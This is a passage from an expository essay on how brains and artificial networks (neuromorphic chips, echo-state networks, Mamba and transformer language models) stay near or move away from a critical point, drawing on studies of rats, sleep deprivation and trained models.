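Short-term synaptic depression is a likely cause, because it weakens the synapses that have just been active. *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity* (Ikeda, Akita and Takahashi, 2025) simulates synapses in which each spike uses up 40% of the available transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across the synapse. The supply then recovers with a time constant of 150 ms. A second spike releases only about 63% as much transmitter as the first if it follows after 10 ms, and about 99% if it follows after half a second. A burst of spikes therefore lowers m within a fraction of a second, without any signal from the rest of the brain.

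The turtle cortex detected stimuli better during its early, non-critical response, and told them apart better once it had adapted and was near criticality. An animal that has just met something new may need detection first. If so, the temporary departure from criticality is useful, and a mechanism that always held the cortex at the critical point would be harmful.

### Recalling a picture

The clearest proposal that people use small shifts towards criticality to perform a mental task comes from a model of memory. In an earlier experiment, patients with electrodes inside their skulls rested, then freely recalled pictures they had seen. During recall, neurons in the visual cortex fired more on average, and the slow fluctuations in their activity grew larger. In *Adaptive proximity to criticality underlies amplification of ultra-slow fluctuations during free recall*, Yellin, Siegel and colleagues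 (2025) asked whether a move towards criticality could produce both changes.

The simulated network has 240 randomly connected units. Its control parameter, G, is the units' gain multiplied by the share of possible connections that exist and by the average strength of those connections. Activity dies out when G is below 1 and grows out of control when G is above 1.

The estimate of the gain, G, for a resting brain came from separate recordings in the auditory cortex. Activity at two sites, one on each side of the brain, had a correlation of 0.56. In the simulation, the most strongly correlated pair of units first reached this value at G = 0.91, and the average pair reached it at G = 0.96. Comparing the slow fluctuations within and between sites narrowed the range to 0.94–0.95. Raising G to about 0.96 then reproduced the changes during recall.

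A move from 0.94 to 0.96 sounds trivial, but it removes a third of the distance to the critical point. In a linear version of such a network, a disturbance lasts for 20 ms/(1−G), which rises from 333 to 500 ms. The power of the slowest fluctuations grows with the square of that duration, so it more than doubles, while fast fluctuations hardly change. (A G of 0.94 isn't further from criticality than an m of 0.98 in any useful sense. The time steps differ, and at m = 0.98 a disturbance lasts only 198 ms.)

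The model shows that a small shift would be enough, but it is much weaker evidence that the shift happens. Yellin and colleagues adjusted both the gain, G, and an extra noisy input to match the recall data, so the change in G depends partly on how much of the effect the fit attributed to each. The resting value came from the auditory cortex, while the recall data came from the visual cortex. Yellin and colleagues also say that their proposal that the brain controls G through neuromodulators is speculation.

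### What keeping a steady firing rate does to the distance

Fast retuning works only if the network stays in the region where small changes have large effects. Synapses change constantly, so a slower mechanism has to keep the network there. The best known is synaptic scaling. *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* describes how cultured neurons grown with altered excitation or inhibition adjust the size of the excitatory currents they receive. In rodents this takes hours to days, and it keeps firing rates stable without disturbing the faster fluctuations that carry information.

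Holding the firing rate steady affects criticality, which helps explain why cultured networks fire in strong bursts with near silence in between, while living cortex is active continuously. Both presumably have the same kinds of neurons and the same plasticity. Wilting and Priesemann (2018) propose that their activity differs because of the strength of external input.

The branching model makes the reasoning easy to follow. If scaling holds the average activity at a fixed value A, then A = h/(1−m), and so

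1 − m = h/A.

The distance to criticality is then the share of spikes that come from outside. If 2% of spikes come from outside, m settles at 0.98. If only 0.1% do, as in a nearly isolated culture, m settles at 0.999, close enough to the boundary that the network produces enormous avalanches separated by long pauses. The mechanism regulates the firing rate, not criticality itself, and the distance follows from the amount of input.

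This gives a testable prediction for a sudden loss of input. Suppose that a network produces 100 spikes per step, of which 2 come from outside, and that closing an eye halves the input. Activity first falls to 50 spikes per step while m stays at 0.98. Scaling then strengthens the synapses until activity returns to 100 spikes per step, raising m to 0.99. The distance to criticality should therefore shrink gradually as the firing rate recovers, and stay smaller for as long as the eye is closed.

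### What happened when rats lost the use of one eye

Ma, Turrigiano and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical circuit dynamics are homeostatically tuned to criticality in vivo*, recorded spikes in the visual cortex of freely moving rats continuously for nine days. The networks normally stayed close to criticality in both light and dark. Closing one eye severely disrupted this, and the network then returned to criticality over 48 hours. The excitatory neurons' firing rates recovered more than 30 hours after the network had returned to criticality. This suggests that the return to criticality was not a by-product of firing-rate regulation in these neurons, because the two should then have recovered together.

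Ma and colleagues judged criticality by whether avalanche exponents satisfied the exponent relation, which Varley and colleagues also tested in their anaesthetised monkey. The predicted power with which avalanche size grows with duration is the duration exponent minus 1, divided by the size exponent minus 1. For a critical branching process this is 2. If the size of recorded avalanches grew with a power of 1.7, the gap would be 0.3. A larger gap means a greater departure from criticality, but it does not show whether the network is subcritical or supercritical.

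In the Washington University in St. Louis release *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing*, Keith Hengen, whose laboratory ran the study, called the exponent relation "the only true signature of criticality" so far. That claim is too strong if criticality means a network whose spikes spread as in a branching process, because a plain random walk also satisfies the relation. Its excursions have exponents of 4/3 for size and 3/2 for duration, which predict a growth exponent of 1.5, exactly the value a random walk has. A slow drift in the rats' visual input could therefore have contributed to the result obtained before the eye was closed. It is less likely to explain why the signs of criticality disappeared and then came back while the input remained abnormal.

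Ma and colleagues investigated how the networks recovered by simulating one in which they could switch firing-rate regulation on or off separately for excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Their results suggested that plasticity in the inhibitory neurons was responsible. This makes sense because changing the strength of inhibition changes how many further spikes a spike can trigger, and therefore m, even before the excitatory neurons' average firing rate has returned to normal. But the evidence for this role comes from the model. To confirm it, researchers would have to block plasticity in the inhibitory neurons of living rats and see whether the network still recovered.

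The eye experiment is still the best evidence that the cortex regulates its distance to criticality. The network returned to its earlier distance while the disturbance continued, and before firing rates were back to normal. Neuroscientists had long thought that firing rates were the regulated quantity.

### How local rules can hold a distance

Ikeda and colleagues showed how local rules can produce this kind of return. They simulated 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons whose connections all started at zero and grew through spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Under this rule, an excitatory synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when the order is reversed. Random noise kept the neurons firing. After the network had settled, the researchers stimulated it once per second for an hour, using each of four patterns 900 times.

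In a simulated network, stimulation with patterns disrupted criticality because the synapses that carried the patterns grew stronger. After the stimulation ended, spontaneous activity returned the network to its baseline within two hours. Repeated stimulation also disrupted criticality in eight cultures of rat neurons, and spontaneous activity restored it. The simulated network kept what it had learned after the recovery, and its activity carried information about the last pattern it had received for longer than before.

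The baseline depended on the plasticity rule. Two numbers, one for excitatory and one for inhibitory synapses, set the balance between strengthening and weakening. With values of 1 and 1.15 the simulated network settled at criticality, with 1 and 1 it was supercritical, and with 1.2 and 1.2 it was subcritical. The same kind of feedback operated in all three cases. Twelve hours after the stimulation, networks were on average somewhat closer to criticality than before it, so the process had a mild bias toward the critical point. But the two numbers largely determined where the network settled. If the brain works in this way, evolution must have selected the plasticity rules, and the feedback does not require those rules to produce exactly m = 1.

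### A long day awake

Being awake stimulates the cortex for many hours, so by the same reasoning it should gradually push the network away from its usual distance from criticality. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation*, kept 26 healthy young adults awake for 36 hours and scanned them nine times with fMRI. They analysed seven of the scans, excluding those from 01:00 and 04:00 because they had no counterpart from the previous night.

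Zhang and colleagues counted an event whenever the signal in a voxel, a cube of brain tissue two millimetres wide, rose more than 2.1 standard deviations above its average. The branching ratio was the average number of events in one whole-brain image divided by the number in the image a second earlier. It rose from 0.98 on the first morning to 1.08 at the end, which they interpret as a drift from near-critical to supercritical activity. Avalanches were already larger by the first evening. The drift was strongest in the networks for vision and for touch and movement, where the ratio reached 1.18 and 1.19 after a night without sleep. The ratio stayed close to 1 in the limbic network, which is involved in emotion and memory.

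The participants also rated their sleepiness after each scan and pressed a button whenever a red dot appeared. The branching ratio was higher when people felt sleepier, even after the researchers adjusted for hours awake. It had no significant relationship with lapses, which were failures to respond within half a second.

This difference is less clear than it sounds, because the correlations with lapses went in the same direction (p = 0.11 for their number and 0.10 for their share) and only 20 people had complete data on lapses, against 23 for sleepiness. Sleepiness began to rise on the first afternoon, whereas lapses became common only after the missed night and then declined during the second day, probably in part because of the body's daily clock. The branching ratio stayed high on that second day, so it seems to follow the accumulated need for sleep better than a person's alertness at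 a given moment.

The absolute values need more caution than the trend:

- Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold for events so that the first scan would come out near critical. The baseline of 0.98 therefore can't show that a rested brain is near criticality.
- An average of ratios can exceed 1 even when activity doesn't grow. If the number of events alternates between 1 and 2, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. Larger fluctuations alone could raise the figure.
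- The step is one second. The m of 0.98 from spike recordings uses steps of 4 ms, and at that rate less than 1% of a disturbance is left after a second. The two values have nothing in common except the digits.

The researchers watched the participants on video but did not record their brain waves, so they could not rule out brief moments of sleep in the scanner, which would be more frequent late in the experiment. The participants slept for 12 hours after the last scan and were not scanned again, so the study has data on the drift but not on the recovery.

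Zhang and colleagues suspect that inhibition weakens during long wakefulness. In their simulated network, inhibitory connections lost 1% of their original strength per hour, or about a third by the end, and inhibitory neurons became harder to excite. Fast rhythms in the simulation first grew and then levelled off, roughly as the branching ratio had in the fMRI scans. When the researchers strengthened excitation instead, the rhythms kept growing. This difference favours weaker inhibition as the explanation, but only indirectly, because they compared the power of a simulated rhythm with the shape of an fMRI curve and did not calculate a branching ratio for the model. Stronger synapses could contribute too. According to a well-known theory, synapses grow stronger on balance during waking, and sleep scales them back.

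### What sleep restores in rats

Hengen's laboratory tested the recovery by recording continuously from the cortex of eight rats for 10 to 14 days. The gap in the exponent relation widened during normal waking and narrowed with sleep. In the dark, the gap was larger after the rats had spent more time moving about, but it was unrelated to time spent quietly awake.

The researchers then kept the rats awake for 90 minutes at a time. The rats' brain activity moved further from criticality, while the neurons' average firing rate and the irregularity of their firing did not change. Normally, activity during an hour of waking was closer to criticality if the rat had slept more in the previous two hours. Distance to criticality was also a better predictor of when a rat would next sleep or wake than slow-wave activity, the standard measure of sleep need.

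In a WashU release, Hengen offers the interpretation that small changes from experience slowly pull the brain away from an ideal state, and that the central purpose of sleep is to bring it back. The experiments support the idea that the brain moves away from this state and returns to it. Calling this the central purpose of sleep is a much larger claim, because sleep also does other things, any of which could restore criticality as a side effect.

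In both the rat and human studies, long waking moved the brain away from its rested condition, but not necessarily in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues' participants became supercritical, while the rats could have become either supercritical or subcritical, because the gap in the exponent relation has no sign.

### Is sleep a departure or a repair?

This evidence that sleep restores criticality seems to contradict the d2 measurements in rats and mice, which placed NREM sleep further from criticality than any other state.

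The d2 measurements compare dynamics during sleep with dynamics during waking, whereas the strongest evidence that sleep restores criticality comes from the waking hour after sleep. Sleep can therefore be far from criticality and still leave the network closer to it on waking. The measures also differ, since avalanche analysis, unlike d2, leaves out the silent periods of slow-wave sleep.

The departure from criticality may itself do the repair. *Making waves* (de Chassey, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made neurons in the motor and touch areas of awake mice switch on and off together, as they do in deep sleep. The mice then needed less recovery sleep in the treated half of the brain, and their memory improved. So part of the benefit of sleep seems to come from this firing pattern, whether or not the animal is asleep. The report mentions no measure of criticality. Measuring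 the treated area's distance to criticality before and after the treatment would test the repair account, which predicts that the treated half would be closer to criticality once normal waking activity resumed.

The simulations by Ikeda and colleagues suggest another reason why a pause might help. Their networks recovered when stimulation stopped and the neurons fired only spontaneously. Sleep is similar in that the cortex keeps firing but responds much less to the outside world. This is only an analogy, because the simulated networks had no slow waves or sleep stages.

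On present evidence, NREM sleep is best described as a regulated excursion in which the cortex temporarily moves away from its waking distance, after which waking activity is nearer criticality. Reading the large d2 of deep sleep as a failure of regulation would be misleading, because the drift in Zhang and colleagues' participants was associated with the absence of this excursion.

### One target or several

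Hengen and Woodrow Shew, a physicist at the University of Arkansas, make the broadest claim about the target of this regulation. In *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, they start from the idea that evolution favours brains that compute well. Development, plasticity and homeostasis all affect how a brain computes, and Hengen and Shew suggest that these very different processes converge on the critical point. Middlebrooks (2025), who interviewed them for his podcast, describes criticality in their view as a homeostatic set point, or goal. In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen calls criticality "the optimal computational state of the brain".

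The eye experiment and the sleep recordings are the strongest support for this. The network returned to the same condition after two unrelated disturbances and stayed there in both light and dark, as if it had a set point. If its distance to criticality depended only on the amount of input, as in the calculation with firing rates, it should have differed between light and dark.

The optimal distance, though, depends on the task. Near criticality, the turtle cortex was better at telling stimuli apart but worse at detecting them. Different areas also seem to keep different distances. Wilting and colleagues cite macaque recordings in which activity lasted progressively longer from sensory areas to areas that combine information over longer periods. They also cite an experiment in which adding spikes to a single neuron in the whisker area of rodent cortex had an effect that lasted at least 50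 ms. With steps of 4 ms, a time constant of 50 ms corresponds to an m of about 0.92, and one of 200 ms to 0.98. It is more plausible that these differences suit what each area does than that they are errors in reaching a shared target of m = 1.

Defenders of a single set point can reply that a system can have a target without always being at it, just as body temperature has a set point but varies over the day. The slow mechanisms could keep the cortex within one range, and the fast ones could move it within that range to suit the task. Wilting and colleagues describe nearly the same arrangement, with a resting state from which the network can move in both directions. The remaining disagreement is about where the resting state lies. Hengen and Shew put it at the critical point, while Wilting and colleagues put it slightly below, because a network at exactly m = 1 could only move below criticality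 or above it, and moving above it risks runaway activity.

The exponent relation can hardly show whether the rats' cortex returned to m = 1 or only to a nearby value such as m = 0.98. In a simple branching process with m = 0.98, avalanches follow the critical power law up to a size of about 5,000 spikes, and only larger ones are much rarer than the law predicts. Exponents fitted to smaller avalanches would therefore look critical, and the measurements of Ma and colleagues would look much the same in either case. A better test would be to estimate m before and after the eye was closed, correcting for unrecorded neurons. This would also show whether the disturbance had pushed m above or below 1.

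A more radical alternative is that there is no critical point to return to. Sipling (2026), in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, argues that the data fit a phase in which activity is correlated over long distances because the system has memory. Unlike a critical point, such a phase covers a range of conditions, so the brain would stay in it through small disturbances without fine adjustment. That would explain why signs of criticality are so common across brains and laboratories. It fits less easily with the rats, whose signs of criticality disappeared when one eye closed and took two days to return. A stable phase could account for the disappearance only if losing half of its visual input disturbed the cortex enough to push it out of the phase, and the return would still need an explanation.

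## Artificial networks whose distance to criticality changes while they run

Artificial networks can also move relative to a critical point while they run. In most of them, something outside the network displaces it, but a few small experimental networks use their own activity to correct themselves. Standard language models today have no such correction built in, although their input and their operators can still change how they behave.

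One neuron is enough to show the difference between these causes. A tanh neuron that feeds back to itself with a weight of 1.5, like the one in the discussion of reservoirs, settles at 0.86 or −0.86. There, each step shrinks a small disturbance to 39% of its size. Three things could change that:

- A constant input of 2 pushes the neuron onto the flat part of tanh, where each step leaves only about 0.5% of a disturbance. The weight stays at 1.5.
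- An engineer lowers the weight to 1, which puts the neuron exactly at its critical point when it has no input.
- An update rule lowers the weight slightly whenever the feedback that reaches the neuron is stronger than the output that produced it. If each step changes the weight, in proportion, by a thousandth of the difference between their squares, the weight falls from 1.5 to about 1.02 in 10,000 steps and keeps approaching 1.

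The input and the engineer can both change the neuron's distance to criticality, but only the update rule regulates it, because the rule would also undo a later change to the weight.

### A chip whose input sets the distance

In *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, Benjamin Cramer, Viola Priesemann and colleagues describe the fullest experiment on how input shifts a network's distance to criticality. They used a neuromorphic chip, whose electronic circuits behave like spiking neurons and synapses. It has 32 neurons with 32 synapses each, a fifth of them inhibitory. They chose how many of each neuron's synapses carried spikes from outside, and the rest connected the neurons to one another.

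All synapses began at zero strength and then followed a local rule. A steady drift strengthened every synapse, and a synapse weakened when the receiving neuron fired just before the sending one. Together the two effects kept each neuron at about 20 spikes per second. This made the amount of input a control parameter, because at a steady firing rate, fewer spikes from outside the network mean a branching ratio m closer to 1.

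With outside input on about a quarter of the synapses, the network fired in irregular bursts. Avalanche sizes followed a power law over two orders of magnitude, with an exponent near 1.5, and m approached 1. With input on 56% of the synapses, the bursts gave way to irregular, unsynchronised firing. In the main experiment m always stayed below 1. A power law in 32 neurons is weak evidence of criticality on its own, but activity also lasted almost exactly as long as m predicts. In software simulations with more neurons, the largest avalanches grew with the size of the network, as expected near a critical point.

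The researchers then used the chip as a reservoir and trained a simple readout on 16 of its neurons. The first task was to count the ones among the last n input bits, and the second was to determine whether that count was odd. For the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the answers are 3 and "odd". The second task is harder because changing any bit reverses the answer, so remembering only part of the sequence is nearly useless.

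The 5-bit sum worked best well away from criticality, and the 25-bit sum worked best close to it. The odd-or-even task gained more from criticality than the sums did, especially when the readout could use only four neurons. On a third kind of task, which combines memory with nonlinear calculation, the best setting again moved closer to the critical point as the task became harder.

Memory explains most of this difference between tasks. With weak input, a neuron's activity carried information about a past input for around 60 ms, compared with about 20 ms for strong input. The longer memory helps in a task that needs 25 bits, but in one that needs five, the older bits only interfere. General measures of capacity did not predict performance on the simple sums. The information that pairs of neurons shared over time rose almost a hundredfold as the network approached criticality, yet the network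 got worse at those sums.

Cramer and colleagues also switched the chip between two states. They let the network settle near criticality with input on 30% of the synapses, then raised the share to 80%. The network reached its new state after about 50 synaptic updates. The return took about 500, perhaps because of critical slowing down. On the odd-or-even task, the strongly driven network did better with 5 bits and the near-critical one with 15. In both directions, the network ended with the same m and the same performance as one that had started from zero at that setting, so its distance to criticality depended on the input and not on its history.

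The chip only partly regulates its own distance to criticality. If someone scrambled the synapses, the plasticity rule should bring the network back to roughly the same distance. But the researchers decided when to change the input. Nothing on the chip detected that a task needed a longer memory and reduced the input in response. Near-critical cortex may differ in this respect, if Wilting and colleagues are right that neuromodulators retune it to suit the task.

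The experiment also has limits as an engineering proposal. The small network tended to become unstable at the weakest inputs. The researchers left out the half of the usual plasticity rule that strengthens synapses when the sending neuron fires first, because including it destabilised the network.

### A rule that holds one distance

Designers of reservoirs usually set the spectral radius once, before use. Schubert and Gros (2021), in *Local homeostatic regulation of the spectral radius of echo-state networks*, propose a rule, flow control, that sets it while the reservoir processes input. Each neuron has its own gain, a number that multiplies everything it receives from the other neurons. At every time step the rule does the following for each neuron:

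1. It takes the recurrent input r, the part of the neuron's input that comes from other neurons in the network, and leaves out the part that comes from outside.
2. It squares r, and it squares the neuron's own output y from the previous step.
3. It calculates R²y² − r², where R is the spectral radius that the designer wants.
4. It multiplies the gain by 1 plus a small fraction, such as a thousandth, of that difference.

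A separate adjustment of the bias keeps the neuron's average activity at a chosen level.

The spectral radius is a property of the whole weight matrix, so no neuron can measure it directly. *A devil's advocate view on 'self-organized' brain criticality* (2021) explains that the rule works because a neuron's activity returns to it after passing through the other neurons, multiplied on average by the spectral radius. The neuron can therefore estimate the radius by comparing the activity that returns with the activity it sent out.

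Suppose the target radius is 1, the actual radius is 1.2 and the average squared output is 0.1. The average squared recurrent input is 1.2² × 0.1 = 0.144. The difference is 0.1 − 0.144 = −0.044, so the gains shrink. They stop shrinking on average when the average squared recurrent input falls to 0.1, which happens at a radius of 1.

Schubert and Gros tested the rule in simulated networks of 500 neurons, each connected to about a tenth of the others. When every neuron received its own random input, the radius settled very close to the target at all the input strengths they tried. The estimates for single neurons were often far off, but the errors averaged out.

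The rule did worse when one binary signal drove all the neurons at once. The radius ended above the target, and the error grew with input strength. The calculation assumes that the neurons' activities are nearly independent, but a shared signal makes them rise and fall together. Averaging the difference over the whole network before updating the gains removed the error, but this requires information that no single neuron has. In a memory task with this kind of input, performance was best with a target radius of about 0.55, because the actual radius then came out near 1.

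Flow control is regulation in a fairly strict sense. Multiplying every recurrent weight in an ordinary reservoir by 1.2 would leave its spectral radius 20% higher. Under flow control, the gains would fall until they cancelled the change, even as input kept arriving. Similarly, in the rats with one eye closed, the network returned to criticality while the eye was still closed.

The rule returns the network to a single point, because the designer chooses R and the rule does not change it when the task changes. The rule regulates the spectral radius, so the distance to the edge of chaos still changes with the strength of the input. Schubert and Gros tested the rule only on inputs with constant statistics. They expect changing inputs to force a compromise, because the rule must adapt slowly to average well but quickly to keep up with the input.

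People choose among several distances to criticality on the chip, while the self-tuning reservoir maintains a single distance. A network that could both change its distance and maintain it would need a second mechanism to adjust R according to the network's own requirements.

### A memory whose decay depends on the input

State-space models are language models that, like reservoirs, keep a running memory as they read. Gu and Dao introduced the best-known type in *Mamba* (2023). At each token, which is a word or piece of a word, a Mamba model changes how quickly its memory fades, unlike a standard reservoir.

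When a token arrives, each of the memory's many cells keeps a fraction exp(−λΔ) of its content and adds something new. The rate λ is fixed after training, but the step size Δ depends on the token. The table uses λ = 1 and the same Δ for every token.

| Step size Δ | Kept after one token | Tokens until half is gone | Kept after 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 69 | 37% |
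| 0.1 | 90.5% | 7 | 0.005% |

Before training, Δ typically lies between 0.001 and 0.1, so the table covers the range in which these models start. The cells also start with different values of λ (1, 2, 3 and so on). At Δ = 0.1, a cell with λ = 10 keeps 37% of its content after one token.

The fraction that a cell keeps plays the same role as m in a branching process. If two copies of a layer start with different memories and read the same tokens, the difference between them shrinks by this factor at each token. The critical value is 1, which would require Δ = 0. Since Δ is always positive, the fraction can approach 1 but never reach it. For small Δ, its distance from 1 is almost equal to λΔ, so a model that raises Δ from 0.001 to 0.1 moves the cell about a hundred times as far from the critical value.

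For a given λ, how much a cell retains over a stretch of text depends on the sum of the Δs. A single token with Δ = 3 erases 95% of a cell with λ = 1, however small Δ was before. *Sessa* (2026) points out that a Mamba layer can therefore retain information for a long time only if Δ stays near zero throughout. If Δ averages just 0.01 over 1,000 tokens, a cell with λ = 1 keeps less than 0.005% of what it held at the start.

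In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025), Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues examined what Δ does in trained models, mainly a Mamba model with seven billion weights. They gave the model lists of 8 to 128 invented facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and then asked about one of them. It recalled facts from the beginning and end of the list better than those from the middle. Recall of the middle facts dropped more when every fact used the same verb than when the verbs varied. Repetition shifted Δ towards faster forgetting, and the researchers attribute the larger drop to this shift.

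The early facts survived in a small group of channels (the parallel memories within a layer), concentrated in a few layers. More than 70% of the cells in each of these channels kept at least 70% of their content across the whole list. Keeping that much over 400 tokens requires λΔ to average less than about 0.0009. Blocking these channels at the first fact sharply reduced recall of that fact, whereas blocking the same number of random channels had little effect. A Mamba model thus contains memories at very different distances from the boundary at the same moment, so no single distance describes the whole model.

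Whether changes in Δ count as regulation depends on how the model calculates it. In the usual form, a layer multiplies the numbers that represent the current token by fixed weights and adds them up to get z, then sets Δ = ln(1 + eᶻ). With λ = 1, the fraction kept is

exp(−Δ) = 1/(1 + eᶻ).

At z = −7 the cell keeps 99.9% of its old memory, at z = 0 it keeps half, and at z = 3 it keeps about 5%. Gu and Dao prove that the simplest form of this memory is the same as a gated recurrent network, an older design in which a number between 0 and 1 sets how much of the old memory to replace. *TIDES* (2026) calls Δ a "learned gate" in Mamba, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 because it no longer stands for elapsed time.

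Gating is the better description, because the formula for Δ includes no measurement of how fast the memory has been fading and no target for that rate. If an engineer doubled every Δ in a running layer, the layer would have no mechanism for reversing the change.

When a model writes text, its output becomes its next input. This creates a feedback loop, because the memory affects the next token and that token affects the next Δ. Training could in principle have shaped this loop to compensate for a memory that fades too quickly. Showing this would require disturbing the model, for instance by doubling every Δ while it writes and checking whether the values it calculates afterwards fall. This would be easy to do, since every number in the model can be inspected. The finding that repeated verbs change Δ shows only that Δ depends on the input.

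### What a deployed language model can vary

Most language models in use are transformers, which do not have this kind of fading memory. For each new token, a mechanism called attention computes how much to draw from each earlier token. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) distinguishes three processes in such a model: a signal passing through the layers, training changing the weights, and the model generating text one token at a time. The weights do not change during generation. Companies disclose little about their leading models, so for those models this description is inferred from the standard design and from open models built the same way.

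A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, because attention responds to the input text, which changes with every token. Farid cites work showing that a simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, the usual training method, on examples in the prompt. The output then changes as if the model had learned from those examples, but only while they remain in the text.

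Normalisation is another candidate for self-correction. It rescales the numbers that represent each token to a standard size, so it responds to the network's own activity. If all the numbers for a token triple, normalisation divides by a number three times as large, and a disturbance of a given size comes out a third as large. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, prove a version of this for attention layers that run in a loop. The limit on how much one step can amplify a disturbance is inversely proportional to the size of the signal entering the normalisation.

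*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) analyses transformers that replace normalisation with functions like tanh, which squash each number separately without measuring the size of the whole signal. These networks are subcritical at the start of training, which helps explain why they need more careful tuning than transformers with normalisation. The result concerns untrained networks, so it doesn't directly describe trained ones.

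Normalisation, like synaptic scaling, holds activity at a set size. But it carries no correction over from one token to the next, and after training it returns the signal to the same scale for every input. It also does not determine the distance to criticality, since a network with signals of constant size can still amplify or erase small differences.

The most obvious control is the sampling temperature T, which the operator sets. A model scores each possible next token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(score/T). If the best token leads the next by 2 points, it is about 55 times as likely at T = 0.5, 7 times at T = 1 and 2.7 times at T = 2. Farid treats T as the control parameter of text generation. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, coherent text appeared only in a narrow band of temperatures. The models repeated themselves below the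 band and became incoherent above it. For some prompts there was no such band.

Raising the sampling temperature T makes it easier for a model to escape a repetitive loop. Suppose the repeated token's logit is 5 higher than the next most likely token's. The chance of leaving the loop at each token is then roughly exp(−5/T), or about 1 in 150 at T = 1 and 1 in 22,000 at T = 0.5. A longer text gives the model more chances to escape, so it can escape at a lower temperature. In real models, the gap also grows as the loop continues, then levels off.

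Farid then tried letting a controller set the temperature. One version raised it whenever a loop began, another deleted the text back to the start of the loop, and a third adjusted the temperature continuously by feedback. All three removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes this to the loop being in the text, while the controllers change only the randomness. The unchanging goal may also be a reason. Switching helped on the neuromorphic chip because different tasks had different best settings, and a test with one kind of task cannot reveal that advantage.

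A frozen model with such a controller regulates its own temperature, so engineers can give a language model this kind of feedback. But the boundary between repetition and incoherence differs from both m = 1 and the edge of chaos, and Farid's experiments do not show that it is a critical point in the strict sense.

### Measurements of trained networks

Training could leave a network near a critical point even if nothing adjusts its distance from that point afterwards. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) measured this distance in 80 trained image classifiers, using the largest Lyapunov exponent across layers. All 80 were supercritical. The more accurate ones tended to be closer to criticality, and measures of criticality alone explained 32–50% of the differences in accuracy, compared with 7–20% for measures of size. The exponent depends partly on the number of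 layers, but the relationship remained when the researchers used a measure that does not. Because the study tested image models, extending the result to language models is an inference.

Studies of attention provide evidence closer to language models. Among the looped attention models that Tomihari and Karakida studied, the accurate ones had a largest Lyapunov exponent close to zero, which puts them near the boundary between convergence and instability. This evidence is still indirect because looped models apply the same layer repeatedly, whereas each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights.

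In *Chaos in reason* (2026), Jaca, Török and Benedek added a small random change to the numbers that represent a prompt, ran language models deterministically and compared the results. The runs separated in sudden jumps but stayed within a limited range, which the researchers see as a mark of chaos. Attention and the layers that follow it amplified disturbances, while normalisation and residual connections counteracted them.

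Chaos in the strict sense is only inferred from this measured sensitivity, because a Lyapunov exponent describes long-run behavior. As Farid notes, a signal passes through only about 6 to 100 layers, and a model that writes text never returns to an earlier state because the text keeps growing. The jumps may also come from the discreteness of text, since a small change can have a sudden effect when it changes which token is chosen.

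Farid found that training makes each layer of Pythia stretch disturbances more, but also makes the directions that successive layers stretch less aligned. A network whose layers all stretch disturbances may therefore amplify them much less from end to end than one would expect from measuring each layer separately.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found what looks like self-correction. At each layer they measured how easily a document's tokens can be told apart from those of other documents, and in how many directions the tokens of one document vary. On a map of these two measures, eight trained models from five families all reached the same small region within roughly the first tenth of their layers and stayed there. Most of 156 networks with random weights drifted away from it. The layers of the trained models pushed the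 signal back towards the region from every direction, while those of the untrained networks pushed it back in one direction and away in another.

The signal returns after a perturbation, but the distance to criticality does not change, because the weights are fixed. Similarly, a marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom without changing the bowl's shape. The two quantities that Song and colleagues measured also describe the geometry of the signal, and no one has shown how they relate to a distance from any critical point.

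Artificial networks come closest to regulating their distance to a critical boundary during training, where one such boundary arises without anyone aiming for it. If the error forms a bowl of curvature c around its minimum, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. The steps settle if c is below 2/η and overshoot more and more if c is above it. Farid reports that training runs at this limit at ordinary step sizes. In a small transformer, he found that the curvature along the actual steps equalled 2/η, although the curvature in several other directions was 5–14% higher. However, this boundary concerns the path of the weights, not the spread of activity through the network.

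Vock and Meisel regulated the spread of activity deliberately. During training they added a penalty, α(λₜ − λ)², where λ is the network's measured Lyapunov exponent, λₜ is the target and α sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits were supercritical for all four ways of choosing the starting weights. With a target of 0, they stayed near criticality and became more accurate. The penalty could also keep them slightly subcritical. The training algorithm measures λ and corrects it towards the target, so the regulation stops when training stops.

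Vock and Meisel also report that networks lose their critical dynamics when they learn one task after another or train on data generated by other models, and that the penalty reduces the resulting loss of performance. They attribute the restoration of critical dynamics in the brain to homeostatic mechanisms such as sleep. For a language model with frozen weights, the equivalent would be for its developer to take it out of use and retrain it with the penalty.

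## Whether consciousness depends on being near criticality

Vock and Meisel held image classifiers near criticality during training, and a designer can put a reservoir network there by setting one number. Whether this matters for consciousness depends on whether a system is conscious when, or because, it is near criticality. The ConCrit framework, which Algom and Shriki proposed in January 2026 and Algom and colleagues restated in October, is the fullest statement of the claim that it is. Their arguments make a link plausible in the human brain but do not show that being near criticality is enough for consciousness, and the October version leaves open whether any artificial network is conscious.

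### Three quantities that peak near a critical point

Algom and colleagues connect consciousness with three quantities that they expect to be greatest near criticality. One is Shannon entropy, which is high when a system produces many different activity patterns about equally often. A network that shows each of eight patterns an eighth of the time has an entropy of 3 bits. If it shows one pattern 93% of the time and the other seven 1% of the time each, its entropy is only 0.56 bits. A network far below criticality resembles the second case because it is mostly silent. A network far above criticality does too, because mass activity leaves little room for other patterns. The range of patterns is widest in between, and Algom and colleagues propose that a wider range allows richer experience.

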